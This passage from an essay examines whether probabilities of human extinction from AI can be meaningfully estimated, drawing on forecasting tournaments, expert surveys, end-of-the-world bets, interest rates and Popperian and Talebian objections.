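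A good theory can help estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer larger ones are. They can also calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.

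Extrapolating to extinction is risky even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a dataset of 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve. Extending the curve to the entire human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times lower.

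That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which a good track record might support. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody should believe a forecaster who has called many elections correctly but then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They also claim that no record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. That claim is too strong, as the recalculation for shared events showed, but the objection about aliens doesn't depend on it.

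They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI research or take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The worst-case rule for a range of probabilities would require checking policies at both ends of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. This claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, so by their own standard it needs the same kind of support as other such forecasts.

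Another reader pointed out that estimates of AI risk, whether high or low, lack a baseline in which nobody takes precautions. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% may therefore mean that precautions are unnecessary, or that people will take them and they will work.

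### What numbers can expose

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who talks about policy makes forecasts. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is giving it a low probability without saying how low. Risks other than AI also lack close precedents. Governments have to think about nuclear escalation, for example, even though nuclear weapons have been used in only one war.

Numbers also make it possible to check an opinion for consistency. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million and the probability of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid for a day at 1%. The sceptic also says that such an attack would raise the probability of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. If the 1% is right, either the total is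 too low or the attack should raise it to no more than one in 10,000. The inconsistency would be hard to notice if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" and "I would be more worried".

Changes in a forecast can be informative too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same months, commentators published articles confidently explaining why it would not.

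This doesn't provide the justification Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, because de Finetti requires only consistency, and a consistent person can put the probability of extinction at 20% or at one in a million. The reply does show that a government can't avoid the problem by declining to give numbers, because it still has to decide how much to spend on risks from AI compared with asteroids or pandemics.

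### Numbers without measurements

A more radical objection comes from followers of Karl Popper, who think that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani accepts Bayesian statistics, which he uses in his machine learning research, but objects to probabilities that no count, measurement or simulation constrains. The philosopher Toby Ord, relying on the overall view of experts, put the chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century at about one in two. Masrani imagines answering, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001%. He thinks nobody would learn anything from the exchange, because anyone can defend any number that way.

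Ben Chugg makes a similar point in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. One person might believe that work on AI safety reduces the risk of extinction by 5%, and another that the reduction is 10⁻¹⁹%, and he sees no way to decide between them. Anyone who refuses to ignore tiny probabilities also faces the problem that even the smaller figure can imply an enormous expected benefit. If the future could contain 10⁶⁴ people, as one estimate has it, 10⁻¹⁹% of them is still 10⁴³.

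One commenter replied to Chugg that people can look at the two forecasters' records on other questions. Someone whose record is inaccurate even for events with a one in ten chance deserves suspicion when claiming precision at one in ten billion, although records can't confirm a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁹%. Chugg preferred to judge the arguments directly. Another commenter thought that nobody has time to do this for every question, and noted that most people accept climate science without being able to check it.

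Evidence can also favour one unmeasured probability over another. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in two should be less surprised when AI systems start to win mathematics competitions than someone who gives 0.00001%. Such progress counts heavily against the lower figure, though it doesn't prove Ord right.

Masrani interprets a good forecasting record differently. Of 37 predictions that Alexander made for 2019 with 80% confidence, 31 came true. Masrani thinks this is evidence about Alexander's sense of certainty but not about the future, since a few hundred pub quiz questions would have provided the same evidence. De Finetti could agree, because he thought that a probability describes the person who holds it. Neither quiz questions nor election forecasts can show whether someone who judges their own certainty well on them also does so on extinction, which is what matters for policy.

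Instead of calculating expected value, Masrani recommends inventing options and criticising them until one survives. Someone deciding whether to quit his job, for example, might do better to think of going part time than to assign utilities to quitting and staying. Masrani says he first decided to do nothing about AI risk, but criticism from Alexander and others changed his mind. He therefore supports work on the problem without needing a probability. His method is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. An obvious criticism of a proposal to spend $100 billion is that the danger is too unlikely to justify that much, which is a claim about probability.

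In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani takes another argument from Popper, that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict what people will discover. The researcher Max Daniel objected that astronomers and climatologists make some long-run predictions. Masrani accepts forecasts about comets and volcanoes, which don't depend on future discoveries, but not forecasts about superintelligent AI. His argument is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about AI in 2080, but it doesn't show that every outcome is equally believable. It also counts against confidence that AI will be safe as much as against confidence that it won't.

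### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the most elaborate attempt to produce better estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts on their own and then worked in teams. The organisers gave prizes for written explanations that improved other people's accuracy. For distant events, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because the outcomes might not be known until 2100.

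These were their probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and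 they overestimated how worried the others were.

Bayesians with different priors can also keep disagreeing, as the three bettors did after 24 safe years at the plant. But those bettors had only the plant's log as evidence. Participants who respected each other's judgement also had the disagreement of other thoughtful people as evidence, and most hardly reacted to it.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants complained that exchanges in written comments were slow, and some doubted that this format could change anyone's mind.

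The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than who is asked. When the institute asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to numbers they already have in mind. If someone's answer can change that much, it is hard to call either figure that person's credence. Experts and superforecasters have probably thought more about the question, and their answers may vary less with wording, but this experiment didn't test them.

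### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

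A sceptic who had bet on the experts' probabilities at the superforecasters' prices would have multiplied their money by about 65 over the four questions. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because all four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. On any one question, the sceptic would have multiplied their money by two to four.

Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts' error was larger. Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that predicted no change. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better figure.

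Faster AI progress would not be enough to make the groups agree either. When asked to assume that AI able to transform the world would exist by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction more than fourfold, but only to about 1%. In a 2023 follow-up, sceptical and worried forecasters came closest to agreeing when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% probability that AI would severely harm humanity in that period, and the worried group gave 40%. Some of the dispute is therefore about when AI will be dangerous, rather than whether it will be.

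Newer surveys use slightly different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey on the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

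*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two other groups. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event. These people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so they were not a random sample, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. Surveys that ask for a probability of extinction can also make extinction seem a bigger concern than it is. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most AI researchers named other, more immediate concerns when they could answer in their own words.

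When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, both groups in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share, even though one put the probability at 3% and the other at 0.38%. That difference would matter much more in deciding whether to halt AI development, which would cost far more.

### Bets that nobody can collect

De Finetti's original way to find out what people really believe was to make them bet. Suppose an accident at the plant would kill everyone on Earth. The bettor would still receive $50,000 after every safe year, but after an accident nobody would be left to collect the $1,000,000. In money alone, the bet is then worth

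(1 − p) × $50,000

which is above zero unless an accident is certain. Someone who thinks an accident 90% likely should accept as readily as someone who thinks it 0.1% likely, so accepting the bet reveals nothing about either person's credence.

The opposite side of such a bet is just as useless. Before the solar eclipse of 11 August 1999, some people predicted that the world would end that day. A believer who bet on it would lose money if the world survived and could never collect if it ended, so refusing the bet was sensible even for someone with no doubts.

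The economist Bryan Caplan partly solved this problem by having the optimist pay in advance. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the money before then.

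At first sight, the break-even probability is 50%, since Yudkowsky gains $100 for certain and loses $200 if the world survives. But he receives the money about 13 years before he has to repay it. If he discounts future money at a rate d a year above inflation, he breaks even when

$100 = (1 − p) × $200 / (1 + d)¹³, so p = 1 − (1 + d)¹³/2

A shorter bet reduces the effect of discounting. Two other people made one in April 2024, in which one paid the other €10,000 in advance in return for €20,000 at the end of 2027, also adjusted for inflation. The table shows the break-even probability of doom for each bet.

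| Discount rate above inflation | 13-year bet | Bet of 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None needed | 29% |

So Yudkowsky's acceptance doesn't show that he thought doom by 2030 was more likely than not. If he discounts future money at 5% a year, any credence in doom above 6% would justify accepting. At about 5.5%, he would find the bet fair simply as a loan, and at 10% he should accept even if he is sure the world will survive.

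The option of a bank loan makes the terms even harder to interpret, because the borrower wouldn't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation gets a better deal from the bank, however likely they think doom is. The optimist runs the risk that a pessimist who expects the world to end before 2030 won't save the money to repay them. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet that Caplan later made on the same terms, paying $250 against $500. These bets put people's reputations at stake and give them a reason to think clearly, but they are a poor measure of credences.

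### Comparisons, precursors and interest rates

Savage's approach was to offer the same prize on two events and see which a person chose. A prize for human extinction is worthless, but the comparison can work with losses instead. In a hypothetical version, a machine will destroy humanity if a ball drawn from an urn with 3 red balls out of 100 is red. A person can either disable the machine or remove all risk of extinction from AI. The catastrophe is equally bad in both cases, so how much the person fears it should cancel out. Someone who chooses to disable the machine has a credence below 3% in extinction from AI. However, the choice is imaginary, and people may answer it as carelessly as they answer a survey.

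People can also bet on a precursor, an event that would make catastrophe more likely but leave everyone able to pay. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US income per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others will lose $60,000 if it doesn't, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other will lose $240,000 if it does. The break-even probability is 60/300, or 20%, before allowing for the possibility that money is worth less to people in a boom that makes almost everyone richer.

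A bet like this can settle a disagreement about AI, but not the one about extinction. Suppose one person gives the boom a 40% chance and thinks it would bring a 1% risk of extinction, while a second gives it a 10% chance but thinks it would bring a 30% risk. If AI could cause extinction only after such a boom, their probabilities of extinction from AI are 0.4% and 3%. The second person is more worried about extinction but would bet against the boom. If the boom happened, that person would lose the bet and become even more worried.

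Interest rates might show what a whole market believes. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push rates up. In a common extension of a rule that goes back to Ramsey, the interest rate above inflation is roughly

impatience + yearly probability of extinction + γ × growth of consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, then an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate exactly as much as an extra 1% yearly risk of extinction. A rise in rates could therefore mean that investors expect AI to make them rich or to kill them.

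The effect would also be too small to detect. A 3% probability of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years since the tournament, adds about 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate, and the superforecasters' 0.38% adds about 0.005 points. Interest rates often move by more than either amount in a day.

### Tetlock and Taleb on extreme events

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, helped run the 2022 tournament. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has long doubted that such tournaments prepare anyone for extremes. In a joint 2013 paper, they distinguished a yes-or-no forecast from exposure, which is how much a person gains or loses depending on the size of the event.

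Suppose two analysts agree on a 5% probability of a war that kills more than 1,000 people. One thinks that, in such a war, the probability of more than x deaths is (1,000/x)², which makes the average toll 2,000. The other uses an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, which makes the average toll 11,000. Their forecasts of whether such a war will happen always get the same score, but they expect 100 and 550 deaths respectively (5% of each average). With an exponent of 1 or less, the average toll would be infinite. Taleb concludes that where losses have such heavy tails, people should reduce their exposure rather than rely on forecasts.

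Taleb's objection is stronger for catastrophes short of extinction. An event that kills more than 10% of all people could kill 800 million or several billion, and a single probability doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and it would kill everyone alive at the time. Taleb's argument that a risk of total ruin calls for precaution, even if nobody can estimate that risk, still applies to extinction.

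Tetlock and his colleagues answered that people don't have to choose between better probabilities and better preparation, since forecasts can help show where preparation is most needed. Precautions can also create risks. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to steer one towards it. titotal thinks such an attack is extremely unlikely, because hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people and it would take many collaborators and very accurate aim. Whether or not titotal is right, someone who wants above all to avoid ruin must still judge whether a natural impact or a deliberate one is more probable.
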